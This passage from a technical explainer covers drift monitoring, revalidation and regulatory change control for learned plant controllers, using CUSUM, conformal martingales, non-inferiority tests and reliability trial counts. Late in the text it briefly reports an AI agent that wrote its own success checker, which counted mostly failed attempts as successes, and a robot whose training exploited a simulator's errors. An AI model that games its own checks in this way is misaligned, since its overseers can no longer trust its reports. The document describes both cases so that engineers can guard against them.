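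Suppose a harmless gust of warm air pushes a five-minute reading two standard deviations up, and the effect fades by 10% per reading. If the data were independent, with k = 0.5, a single reading of 2 would add 1.5 to S, and the following readings would soon bring S back down. But because the effect persists, the next four readings average 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 and 1.31, and S reaches 5.7 at the fifth reading, causing a false alarm within 25 minutes. If disturbances of that size arrive all the time, the average time between false alarms will be much shorter than 39 hours.

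Johnson and Bagshaw warned in the 1970s that the chart "is not robust with respect to departures from independence", a passage quoted in *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process*. Charts that track several variables at once have the same weakness. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) tested one designed to run 370 samples between false alarms and found that it gave significantly more false alarms on autocorrelated data.

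*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) lists several remedies, including sampling less often and charting the prediction errors of a time-series model. Larsen and colleagues describe a drawback of the second. A time-series model predicts each reading from earlier ones, so after a lasting shift it soon predicts readings near the new level. If each reading retains 90% of the previous reading's deviation, the shift appears at full size in the first prediction error and at a tenth of that size in all later ones. A shift of one standard deviation in the raw readings therefore moves the prediction error by 2.3 of its own standard deviations for five minutes and by 0.23 from then on. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 may need a hundred readings or more to detect the smaller shift.

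Daily averages are a simpler way to detect slow drift. With the same 90% carry-over, a day's 288 readings hold about as much information on the mean as 15 independent ones, so the daily average scatters about a quarter as much as a single reading. A lasting shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, invisible in the five-minute data, is then a full standard deviation in the daily data, and the chart detects it in about ten days. Week-long hot spells still make one day's average correlate with the next, which is a good reason to chart residuals instead of raw temperatures. The review also mentions a standard guideline of 100 to 125 observations for setting up a chart. Ten hours of five-minute readings would meet that guideline but would not cover even one night and one afternoon, while the same number of daily averages takes about four months to collect.

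### A reference period that moves

Like time-series models, monitoring programs can adapt to the fault they should report. Many compare the latest data with the last 30 days so that they don't need a separate correction for the seasons. In the fouling branch, the valve residual rises by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations a month, and the 30-day average lags half a month behind. The program therefore measures a difference of only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations for the whole twenty months.

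With k = 0.5, such a small difference from the previous month triggers an alarm about every 139 samples, compared with every 465 when nothing is wrong. The owner might get four alarms in twenty months, and a busy engineer would dismiss all four because each shows only a trivial deviation from the month before. A comparison with a fixed reference would show that the valve had moved ten standard deviations from where it began.

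A moving reference does help detect sudden faults, because recent weeks resemble today more closely than last year does. An owner can run both a moving and a fixed reference. The fixed reference should change only when somebody decides that a new state of the plant is acceptable, and that person should record their name, the date and the reason. Some software changes the reference automatically. The monitor in Oda's study adopts the new data as its reference after each alarm. This suits an experiment where the only possible response is to update the model, but in a plant it could make data from a fouled exchanger the reference for normal operation.

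### Testing at every decision

Without CUSUM, a monitor could test every reading separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. At 288 decisions a day, this would produce an average of 2.9 false alarms a day and about 21,000 over the controller's life. If the readings were independent, 94% of days would have at least one false alarm.

Dividing the 1% by 288 lowers the rate to one false alarm in 100 days, but a reading must then be almost four standard deviations out to trigger an alarm. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, it would take about 690 readings, or 58 hours, to get one that far out. A one-sided CUSUM with the same false alarm rate has a threshold h of about 8.4, by an approximation used in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024). It would detect the shift in about 17 readings because it accumulates evidence from earlier readings,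 which separate tests discard.

The same problem arises when an engineer keeps all the data and reruns an ordinary significance test as more come in. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong about that often when they checked it once, but when they checked it after each batch of data, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

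One proposed test remains valid however often anyone checks it. The owner defines a loss between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of each day that the water temperature was more than half a degree off target, and a tolerance for how much worse it may get. The method computes an upper bound on the normal loss from the reference data and a lower bound on the current loss from the live data. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold at the same time with a stated probability. The method gives a warning only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If the loss stays within the tolerance, even when a mild summer shifts the inputs, the chance of ever getting a warning is at most the level the owner chose, such as 1%.

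A test that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm can be slow to detect harm in a controller that has been in service for years. In the version that allows for gradual drift, the live loss is averaged over the whole period since monitoring began, so good years dilute bad months. Suppose the loss was 2% for 1,000 days and then jumped to 10%, with a tolerance of 3 points. Even with no statistical uncertainty, the average would pass 5% only after another 600 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a fix, which is to start a new test at every time step and respond to the first warning from any of them. This replaces the lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm with a minimum average time between false alarms. The detection delay shortens as the harm grows, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related scheme.

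Conformal martingales provide the same kind of guarantee by keeping a running score. Each new residual gets a p-value, the fraction of all residuals so far that are at least as large. While nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The score starts at 1, and each reading multiplies it by a factor such as 1.5 − p, which averages 1, so the score is not expected to grow. If residuals grow, small p-values become more frequent and the score rises. A run of p-values at 0.05 multiplies the score by 1.45 each time and takes it past 100 at the thirteenth reading. If nothing has changed, the probability that the score ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Statisticians call the wider family of running scores with this property e-processes. If nothing has changed, their expected value is at most 1 whenever someone decides to stop.

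This guarantee also assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Raw plant readings violate this assumption when they are seasonal and autocorrelated. Daily residuals come closer to satisfying it.

### How the methods compare

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, compared martingales with the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas on three real datasets, with a lifetime false-alarm rate of 1% for both. After a harmful change in P(y|x) in the medical-expenditure data, the martingales raised an alarm after 116 samples on average, against 537 for the sequential test. The averages were 190 against 603 on bicycle hire and 173 against 803 on superconductors. Their own method adds weights that adjust for mild input shifts, so these shifts don't trigger an alarm as they would with an ordinary martingale. It also runs a second martingale on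 the inputs alone. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far for the model, and if only the main one does, P(y|x) has probably changed.

Oda tested this method and several others on simulated streams of 20,000 samples with a change halfway through. Two kinds of stream had a change in P(y|x), one had a change in P(x) only, and one had none. Converted to five-minute readings, the main results are:

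| Method | What it watches | Runs with false alarms | Missed changes | Delay when it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | Prediction errors | 13% | 5% | 7.5 hours to 2.4 days |
| ADWIN | Prediction errors | 18% | 60% of the milder P(y\|x) changes | 5 hours to 18 days |
| D3 | Inputs | 0% | All P(y\|x) changes | 3.5 days |
| WATCH, as rebuilt by Oda | Inputs and outcomes | 20% | 60% of the milder P(y\|x) changes | 3 hours to 19 days |
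| Oda's two-part monitor | Inputs and outcomes | 0% | 0% | 1.7 to 5.7 days |

Oda designed both the winning method and the test used to compare the methods, and worked mostly with simulated data. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The results for the other methods are probably more useful. When Oda adjusted Page–Hinkley until it gave no false alarms, it missed all the milder changes. Oda plainly reports that WATCH found sharp changes within three to five hours, far sooner than Oda's own method.

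D3's failure may matter less in a control loop than the table suggests. A test on inputs alone misses a change in P(y|x) if P(x) stays the same, as it did in these simulations. In the cooling branch, fouling also shifts the valve openings, so a method like D3 would have a fair chance of detecting the fouling if its inputs included the controller's actions.

Oda also measured the effects of wrong diagnoses. Retraining after a change in P(x) alone used 2,000 labelled outcomes and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A chemical plant that takes two laboratory samples a day would need almost three years to collect that many outcomes.

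### Measures from control engineering

Control engineers had ways to measure a loop's deterioration before learned models became a concern. The best known is the Harris index, which Thomas Harris proposed in 1989. Every loop has a delay between moving a valve and seeing the effect, and no controller can remove the variation that arises during that delay. The index divides this unavoidable variance by the observed variance. The closer the value is to 1, the less a better controller could reduce the variation.

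An engineer can compute it from ordinary operating records, as long as the delay is known. Fit a time-series model to the deviations from target, which gives the average course of a disturbance after it enters the loop: a size of 1 at first, then ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on. The unavoidable variance is proportional to the sum of the squares up to the end of the delay, and the total variance to the sum of all of them. If a disturbance fades by 10% per reading and the delay is three readings, the index is

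(1 + 0.81 + 0.656) / 5.26 = 0.47

so better control could at most halve the variance. The trend is more informative than the value. A loop that falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in a year has deteriorated, or somebody has retuned it.

The Harris index would not have detected the fouling, because the PID loop held the temperature as tightly as ever until the valve reached its limit. The index also does not measure cost, so it is of little use for judging a learned model that the owner bought to save electricity. Here it is suited to monitoring the conventional loops underneath the model. If one of those loops becomes sluggish, it reaches the model's targets late, and the model's results look worse for reasons unrelated to its weights.

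Tests for model–plant mismatch check directly whether an action still has the effect that the frozen model predicts. An engineer adds a small test signal to the action and checks whether the residuals correlate with it. Disturbances such as the weather also affect the residuals, but they are unrelated to the test signal, so a correlation means that the plant's gain or delay has changed.

### From an alarm to its cause

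An alarm is evidence that something has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, points out that what to do about it is a separate decision. There is little guidance on that decision. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. This work led to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026).

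Rao and colleagues name six kinds of monitoring. Drift belongs mainly to the first, which checks whether a system continues to work as intended. The others cover infrastructure, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Rao and colleagues found no trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools in any of the six. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and how to respond when a monitor finds an anomaly. One participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools.

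The report collects opinions and published claims, mainly about generative AI, and does not measure how well any method performs, so the owner of a cooling plant cannot use it to choose a control chart. It does include a suggestion that research outside AI may have useful methods under different names. That is surely true for plants, since CUSUM and the Harris index are both long established. No standard yet provides a procedure for applying them to a learned controller, so the owner has to write one.

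A sensible first step is to compare the date of the change with the maintenance log. A CUSUM estimates that date as the last time S was at zero. If the sum began to climb on the day a contractor replaced a flow meter, the replacement may explain the drift. The number of affected signals also narrows the possibilities. A residual that moves in one branch suggests a valve or an exchanger, whereas the same movement in every branch suggests a shared sensor or a software change.

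The next step is to check the sensors, because this is easy and a wrong reading can look like almost any other fault. A technician compares the suspect instrument with a calibrated one, or the engineer uses a heat balance. The heat the water gains equals its flow times its specific heat times its temperature rise, which should match the heat the chillers remove. If the two no longer agree, at least one instrument is wrong.

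The engineer then checks the software by comparing the hashes of the running files with those in the manifest, which shows whether anyone has changed the weights or settings. Matching files can still give different actions if a library, a processor or an upstream program has changed. To test for this, the engineer replays reference cases, which are stored sets of measurements with the actions that the controller chose for them at approval. Replay is the main check available for a hosted model. It should begin with raw sensor values so that it also tests the unit conversion and averaging. Differences in the last decimal place are normal between processors, but a change in fan speed from 60% to 70% is not.

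If the sensors and software are in order, the plant itself has probably changed, which an operator can check by testing it. On a mild day, with the branch's valve in manual, the operator alternates it between 85% and 90% every half hour. A clean exchanger delivers 4.5 kW more at 90% than at 85%, and one that has lost 15% of its gain delivers 3.8 kW more. If each half-hour average scatters by 0.5 kW, a single comparison cannot distinguish them. Ten comparisons reduce the uncertainty to about 0.22 kW, which is small enough to show the 0.7 kW difference clearly. The test takes ten hours and moves the water temperature by less than 0.2 °C in the 5,000 kg branch. The operator needs a temperature limit at which to stop the test.

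It makes sense to blame the model only after these checks. Oda's scheme recommends retraining whenever P(y|x) has changed, and in finance or advertising there may be no alternative. But a plant owner can often reverse the change. If a crew cleans the exchanger and the valve residual returns to zero, the model still fits the plant. Retraining makes sense when the change is permanent, such as a new chiller, or when the controller meets conditions that its training data barely covered. Until the engineers know whether the model needs retraining, the owner can restrict what the controller may do without approval.

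## Revalidating a changed controller and recording the evidence

Suppose the owner of the cooling plant replaces a worn-out chiller with a larger one in year six. The change is permanent, so the engineers retrain the model with data from the new machine. Nobody has tested the new weights, and the old model was tested on the plant with the old chiller. The owner therefore needs revalidation, which means new tests to show that a changed controller, or an unchanged one in changed conditions, is still fit for its stated use.

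### What triggers revalidation

A new model should trigger revalidation, as should a changed limit or prompt, a replaced sensor or a new use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, adds firmware updates, changes to a network or cloud service, new users and newly discovered hazards. People who are not responsible for the model initiate many of these changes. A technician who replaces a flow meter may not know that a learned model uses its readings, so the work order should include a question about whether the part feeds the controller.

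A drift alarm also triggers revalidation if engineers have checked the sensors, software and plant without finding a cause, because something has changed and they cannot tell which old test results it affects.

Evidence also needs an expiry date, because some changes leave no record and raise no alarm. But a date alone is a crude rule. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing* that recent evidence can be wrong and old evidence can still be valid. They want conditions that state which changes invalidate a claim, which monitoring signals are sufficient warning, and how much retesting must follow.

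Few researchers have worked on such conditions. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers on validating agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Only 14 papers (5.3%) were mainly about whether evidence stays valid as a system and its surroundings change, compared with 105 about how well systems behave on their tasks. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure the number of publications, not their quality. The review also covers agentic systems, so it does not show how much control engineers know about retesting.

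### From a change to the tests to repeat

An approval combines several claims. For the cooling plant, these might be that the water stays within 0.5 °C of target at least 98% of the time, that the model uses no more electricity than its predecessor, and that the fallback controller can take over from any state the model creates. An impact analysis lists the claims that a change could invalidate and the tests that would re-establish them.

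| Change | Claims it could invalidate | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | All claims about the model's actions | The full set |
| Higher limit on water temperature | Rooms stay cool at the new limit, and the fallback can recover from it | Simulated hot days at the limit, takeover by the fallback |
| Changed prompt for a hosted language model | Answers are in the right format and within the rules | Replay of all recorded fault cases |
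| Replaced sensor | The model reads the right value in the right units | Calibration, replay from raw sensor values |
| New use, such as a server room | The reward function and limits suit the purpose | New limits first, then the full set |
| Unexplained drift alarm | Any claim that assumes the plant behaves as it did in the reference period | Tests on the plant itself, then simulation with the results |
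| Expired evidence | Claims past their date | The same tests with recent data |

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a systematic way to do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims to evidence. Engineers first work down from the main claim, updating every claim that refers to an outdated description of the system and checking whether the argument still holds. They then work up from the evidence and decide which old results can support the updated claims.

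For ordinary software, tools can find the tests that depend on an edited line of code and rerun only those. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains that these tools don't work for a retrained model, because they can't detect a change in behaviour when no code has been edited. Retraining on data from the new chiller could alter the model's actions on a winter night when that chiller is off. The table therefore prescribes the full set of tests for a new model.

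People also forget which tests depend on which parts. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, proposes recording the component versions that each check covered and marking a check as stale when any of those versions changes. Suppose a safety rule caps fan speed at 50 and a software update changes the unit from percent to hertz. On a 50 Hz motor, the cap used to limit the fan to half speed but now allows full speed. The rule's last test is no longer valid, even though nobody edited the rule.

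*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends targeted tests for minor changes and re-evaluating the system when a change affects the hardware, hazards, physical authority or core behaviour. It does not define the limit of a minor change, so each owner has to set it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* infers its requirements from the failures it reviews, and testing them over several generations of a self-revising machine remains an open problem.

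Even a complete set of tests misses some failures. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) found in experiments that new combinations of events exposed failures in programs that had passed every current test. Engineers should therefore add a test case after every incident.

### Replay and simulation

Replay helps engineers trace a drift alarm, and it is also the easiest test to run on a new model. Engineers run the new model on recorded measurements and compare its actions with the old model's actions and the plant's limits. They can replay a year of the cooling plant's log, about 105,000 decisions, and add rare cases such as heatwaves and failed sensors. Replay exposes swapped inputs, wrong units and actions outside the limits.

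Vyas and colleagues recommend the same for language models that propose recovery actions. The plant's software should log the model's identifier with every decision, and engineers should replay a set of recorded faults at every update. They should accept the update if the validator approves the updated model's proposals, even when the wording differs. Vyas and colleagues expect an update to break the output format more often than it worsens the reasoning, and a program can easily check the format.

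Replay cannot show how the plant would have responded to the new model's actions. Suppose the old model set the chilled-water target to 7 °C on a recorded afternoon and the new one would have chosen 9 °C. The next reading the new model receives is still 7.1 °C, because the old model's action produced it. If 9 °C would have overheated a server room by four o'clock, the replay would not show it. Replay can also count a good action as an error merely because it differs from the recorded one, a problem that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes for self-driving cars.

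*Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026) describes a controller that saves energy by putting mobile-network transmitters to sleep. Using a week of real data, the researchers could estimate the extra hours of sleep but not the effect on users' connection speeds, because no one had carried out the controller's actions. They had to assume a worst-case increase in load instead.

*Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) measured how often replay gives misleading results by comparing methods of estimating a simulated robot's position under 24 sensing conditions. In five of them, the method with the smallest replay error was not the best once its estimates steered the robot. Choosing the method that best predicted 20 steps ahead without new measurements led to the wrong choice in 18 of the 24.

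In a simulator, the new model's actions affect the next reading, and engineers can test heatwaves and pump failures that the plant has never had. But the results depend on how well the simulator predicts the effects of actions that the old controller seldom took, and the plant's logs contain little evidence about those.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, ran into this problem with a learned controller for chilled-water valves in hotels, which also works on a five-minute cycle. Their first simulator predicted what would happen next from the seven most similar moments in the building's log. In the log, valves were open when rooms were hot, and on some units the simulator reproduced that correlation instead of the cooling effect. On most units of this kind, moving the valve had no effect. On 26 of 45 units, the simulator also showed energy use falling as the valve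 opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. A rule that forced the right direction cut the energy error about sixfold, but the team eventually gave up the simulator and trained directly on the building's records.

A simulator can therefore predict the usual course of events well and still be wrong about the effects of alternative actions, as *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) warns. The best check is an experiment on the plant. If opening a valve from 85% to 90% adds 4.5 kW of cooling in the real branch, it should add about as much in the simulator.

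A model trained and tested in the same simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes PlayWorld, a robot system in which prolonged training inside a learned simulator could keep raising the simulated score while success on the real robot fell. Testing with amounts of fouling, delay and sensor bias that differ from those used in training reduces this risk.

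### Hardware in the loop and shadow running

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the computer that will run the new model receives simulated sensor signals through its real connections and must respond in real time. This can expose late responses, rounding errors and failures to reconnect, which a simulation on an office computer would miss. Engineers also inject faults. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests injecting sensor bias, wrong timestamps, processing delays and network loss, and recommends checking whether the system detects and contains each fault as well as whether it fails.

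Faults at these connections are easy to overlook. Ali and colleagues' software tests found that 78 of 104 units reported the AI as active while the software was withholding its commands, but their plan has no hardware-in-the-loop stage. Such a stage would also have limits, because the building's physics would still be simulated and each four-hour episode would run in real time. Engineers can run a few dozen episodes this way, but not thousands.

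In shadow running, the new model receives live data and computes actions, which the software logs but does not carry out. Ali and colleagues have run their first-generation controller this way on 104 hotel units since 19 September 2026. They soon found that the fans in one type of unit were off in 23% of cycles, although the exported training data had shown fans always on. The model had never trained on that type, and its commands to those units jumped between extremes. Because of a broken meter, they could not yet assess energy use.

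Shadow running reveals such differences between old data and the live site, but like replay, it does not show how the plant would respond to the new actions. The old controller still moves the valves and keeps the plant in states that suit the old controller. The test also covers only the weather that occurs during the run. At Yokkaichi, operators went further and carried out the proposals they accepted, but the plant's response to the ones they rejected remained untested.

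Ali and colleagues treat shadow running as evidence about the controller's advice, not about the controller's effect on the building. They use a replay of sixty days of records to support their claim that the controller is fit to take over, but conclude that only a period in control can show that it is better. They estimate that measuring a 10% energy saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks of active control, and that a 5% saving would take about four months.

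### Showing that the new model is no worse

The retrained model need not be better than the old one. It has to work with the new chiller without getting appreciably worse at anything else, and statisticians call a test of this kind a non-inferiority test. The owner first chooses a margin M, the largest loss of performance that is acceptable. Engineers then simulate n independent days twice, once with each controller, using the same weather and starting state. For each day, they calculate d, the new controller's percentage of time off target minus the old one's. The new controller passes if

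mean(d) + 1.645 × s / √n < M

where s is the standard deviation of d. The left side is the upper 95% confidence limit for the true difference.

Suppose M is 0.5 percentage points, s is 2 points, and the new model is off target 0.1 points more often on average. With 200 days, the upper limit is 0.1 + 1.645 × 2 / √200 = 0.33, and the model passes. With 30 days, the limit is about 0.7, and the model fails because the data are too few to rule out a loss larger than the margin. An ordinary significance test on the same 30 days would find no significant difference, which an engineer might misreport as "no worse".

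If the two controllers are equally good, the test needs about 99 days to have an 80% chance of passing:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / M)²

Halving the margin quadruples that number.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* discusses a stricter rule that admits an update only when the lower confidence limit on its improvement is above zero. The review describes a synthetic experiment by Ma and Wu in which this rule admitted no updates with a cautious method of calculating the limit and 31.6% with a less cautious one. The rule suits a robot that proposes its own improvements, but a plant owner who has bought a new chiller needs a model that can run it, even if performance is no better.

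Small losses can add up under non-inferiority testing. Ten successive releases could each pass with a margin of 0.5 points and together make the controller up to 5 points worse. The engineers should therefore also compare each release with the first accepted one, or with a fixed limit such as 2% of time off target. A fixed limit also matters here because the old model never trained with the new chiller and may now control the plant badly, so matching it would prove little.

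An average can also hide a serious loss in a few cases. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends checking whether the new version fails any case that the old one handled. If the new version saves electricity all year but lets a room overheat after every power cut, the owner should not accept it.

### How many clean trials are enough

The owner may want to show that a serious failure, such as an overheated server room, is rare. If each trial fails with probability x and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − x)ⁿ, the formula from which Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, begin. To show at 95% confidence that x is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need enough trials that a controller with exactly that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

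0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The number of clean trials needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit is about 3 divided by that limit. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials in total, and with two failures it takes about 6,300. Engineers who correct the model after a failure have a new model, so they have to start counting again.

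For the cooling plant, a trial could be a simulated four-hour episode with a randomly chosen starting state, load and weather. Three thousand episodes cover 12,000 hours of operation, which a simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time completes in 12 hours. Starting states, loads and weather must occur in the same proportions as in real use. If engineers pick mostly heatwaves, they will mostly measure how often the controller fails in heatwaves. The result applies to the real plant only as far as the simulator is accurate.

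The controller makes 3,000 live decisions in about ten and a half days, but these can't replace 3,000 independent tests because they share the same spell of weather, fouling and sensor errors. Suppose that on one day in 100 an unusual combination of load and humidity makes the controller get 10% of its decisions wrong, and that it makes no mistakes on other days. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The chance that a ten-and-a-half-day test includes no bad day is 0.99^10.4, so the test would pass this controller about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Lowering that to 5% would take 299 independent days, and more if the bad days come together in one humid week.

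Salako and Zhao give several reasons why failures cluster. The inputs that cause them tend to lie close together, so a plant that enters a region of such inputs may stay there for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. Salako and Zhao warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

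Salako and Zhao also report that, in some scenarios, a cautious assessor should have less confidence after a run without failures than after a run with some. This is likely because a run without failures may mean only that the test never reached a bad region, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster.

Strictly, a new model starts with no trials, which would make frequent retraining very expensive. Salako and Zhao mention earlier work by Littlewood and colleagues that allows some credit for the old system's record when there is evidence that the new one is no more likely to fail. A non-inferiority test can contribute to that evidence, although a test of average performance reveals little about rare failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case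 probability that software will run without failure in future, which is closer to what an owner wants to know. Their model treats failures as a Bernoulli process, which assumes that every run has the same chance of failing, but this assumption does not hold for long in a drifting plant.

### A sample revalidation record

A revalidation record ties one release to its tests, results, limits and approvers. The record for the retrained cooling controller might look like this:

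| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release hash | Release 7, SHA-256 beginning 4be190c7; replaces release 6 |
| Reason for change | Larger chiller in position 2 since 14 March, year 6 |
| Data version | Plant log from 1 April of year 5 to 31 May of year 6, without 11 days when a flow meter was faulty |
| Simulator and scoring versions | Simulator 4.2, fitted to valve and chiller tests in June; scoring program 2.0 |
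| Date of pass limits | 3 June, before any test |
| Replay of 105,120 decisions | Limit: no action outside the plant's limits. Result: none |
| 200 paired simulated days | Limit: at most 0.5 points more time off target than release 6. Result: 0.1 points, upper confidence limit 0.33 |
| 3,000 independent simulated episodes | Limit: no overheated server room. Result: none |
| 40 faults with hardware in the loop | Limit: fallback takes over within 10 seconds. Result: 40 of 40, slowest 6 seconds |
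| 42 days of shadow running | Limit: no missed decisions. Result: 2 missed of 12,096 |
| Known exceptions | Both missed decisions fell in a planned network outage, and the operations manager accepted them. No live data above 29 °C outdoors |
| Permitted conditions | Outdoor temperature up to 38 °C, cooling load up to 9 MW, both chillers available |
| Approvers | A control engineer for the tests and the operations manager for use; neither trained the model |
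| Expiry | 31 July of year 7, or the next change that triggers revalidation |

The engineers set the pass limits before testing so that the results cannot influence the limits. If they chose the non-inferiority margin afterwards, they could pick one that the model had already met.

The record should also include results that miss a limit, so that a later engineer can tell a deliberate exception from an oversight. Ali and colleagues set acceptance limits for a second model, which estimates how much energy a hotel would have used without the AI. It met the limits for accuracy and scatter, but its bias was 7.85% against a limit of 5%. They deployed it anyway and published the miss, explaining that the building had used 26% more energy than a year earlier for the same peak heat and humidity. The model's estimate later came within 0.07% of total energy use over a separate 46-day period, which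 supports their decision.

The scoring program needs a version number because it can also be wrong. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports a simulated experiment in which an AI agent wrote its own program for recognising success. Of the 699 later attempts the program counted as successes, 91% had failed. If an owner finds such an error in year nine, the version number shows which releases need new tests.

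Operators need the part that states the permitted conditions. In the sample, only simulation supports the range from 29 to 38 °C, so an owner might allow operation in that range only while an operator is watching. Engineers can also program the monitoring software to raise an alarm when the plant leaves the permitted range.

### Controllers that keep learning

These tests take weeks, and a controller that learns from every reading changes its weights 288 times a day. A 42-day shadow test would cover about 12,000 slightly different versions of the model, but not the version in use when the test ends.

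A common solution is to let a copy learn and to release only frozen snapshots. The second version of Ali and colleagues' controller works this way. Each night at 2 a.m., the copy trains for up to 10,000 steps on the building's own records. Software then scores the result on Sunday data held out from training. A snapshot that qualifies replaces the model in service, and the engineers can restore the old one by copying a file. Each day's decisions therefore come from one identifiable model. But the nightly score is far weaker evidence than the full set of tests, and it has the same blind spot as replay because it uses recorded data.

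The engineers can also limit how much each update changes the controller's actions. Ali and colleagues' training method penalises the copy for departing from the actions of the model in service. In a trial on recorded data, without this penalty and some other corrections, the valve commands drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from those of the existing control system. For the shadow trial of the new version, the team specified that the median difference from the original model must stay within 5 points over four weeks. They have not yet published results. Using the original model as a fixed reference helps reveal gradual drift, since a shift of half a point a night could otherwise reach 15 points in a month unnoticed. However, because the limit applies only to the median, almost half of the commands could differ by any amount without breaking it.

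A fixed limit outside the learned model gives firmer protection. In Ali and colleagues' system, no command may move a valve more than 10 points in one cycle, and training cannot alter this rule. Engineers can test the rule once and rely on it for every later snapshot, as long as nobody changes the rule or the hardware. But the rule does not stop a model from moving a valve the wrong way in small steps.

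The same system contains a forecasting model that does learn every five minutes. A cap on each update limits how far one corrupt reading can move the model's weights. In a replay of 18 months of data, the model stayed accurate without separate retraining. The controller does not yet use its forecasts, so a bad forecast cannot move a valve.

The main objection to frozen snapshots is that by the time engineers have validated a model, it is weeks out of date, and a newer one might control the plant better. One response is to validate the learning procedure instead of each model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises live trials on the cooling systems of a university campus and a mixed-use building. The AI and the existing controller ran on alternate days for about three months per site, and the AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building.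 The AI retrained daily, so these savings came from dozens of models. The savings are evidence that the procedure worked under those conditions, but they do not show that the next model will be safe.

Experiments on whether to test every update give mixed results. In Ma and Wu's synthetic task, always adopting the latest update led to better learning than either of their acceptance rules. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, however, describes a robot program that deteriorated within a few rounds when researchers accepted every revision. When a revision had to beat the current version first, success on simulated tasks that the program had not practised rose from 51% to 67%. Neither experiment involved equipment that a bad update could damage.

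The lag matters little for the cooling plant. Fouling widens the valve opening by about 0.8 percentage points a month, so six weeks of testing leave the model about 1.2 points behind, which the PID loop easily corrects. The lag matters more when a new chiller changes the plant overnight, but the owner can run the plant on the fallback controller until the retrained model has passed its tests. A model that learned while in service would instead spend its first days with the new chiller making untested decisions.

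## When a change needs a regulator's approval

The owner of the cooling plant can decide alone when a retrained model is good enough to install. The manufacturer of a medical scanner or a car often cannot, because a public authority approved the product and some changes invalidate that approval. If every change did, a manufacturer might wait months to release a corrected model, but if none did, the approval would soon no longer match the product. Regulators have several ways of deciding which changes need a new approval, and an unregulated owner can borrow from them.

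### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. As an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

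Section 515C is law and covers devices of every kind. The FDA's advice on writing a plan for an AI device is guidance, which the agency finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The agency states, in a passage quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens, that "guidance documents do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Plans are optional, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) presents them as a way to improve a device repeatedly without a submission for each change.

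FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes the three parts of a plan. The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states whether the change will be automatic or manual, and whether it will reach every device or only some sites. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Typical examples are retraining on new data of the same type and accepting the same signal from a new source. The device must keep its intended use.

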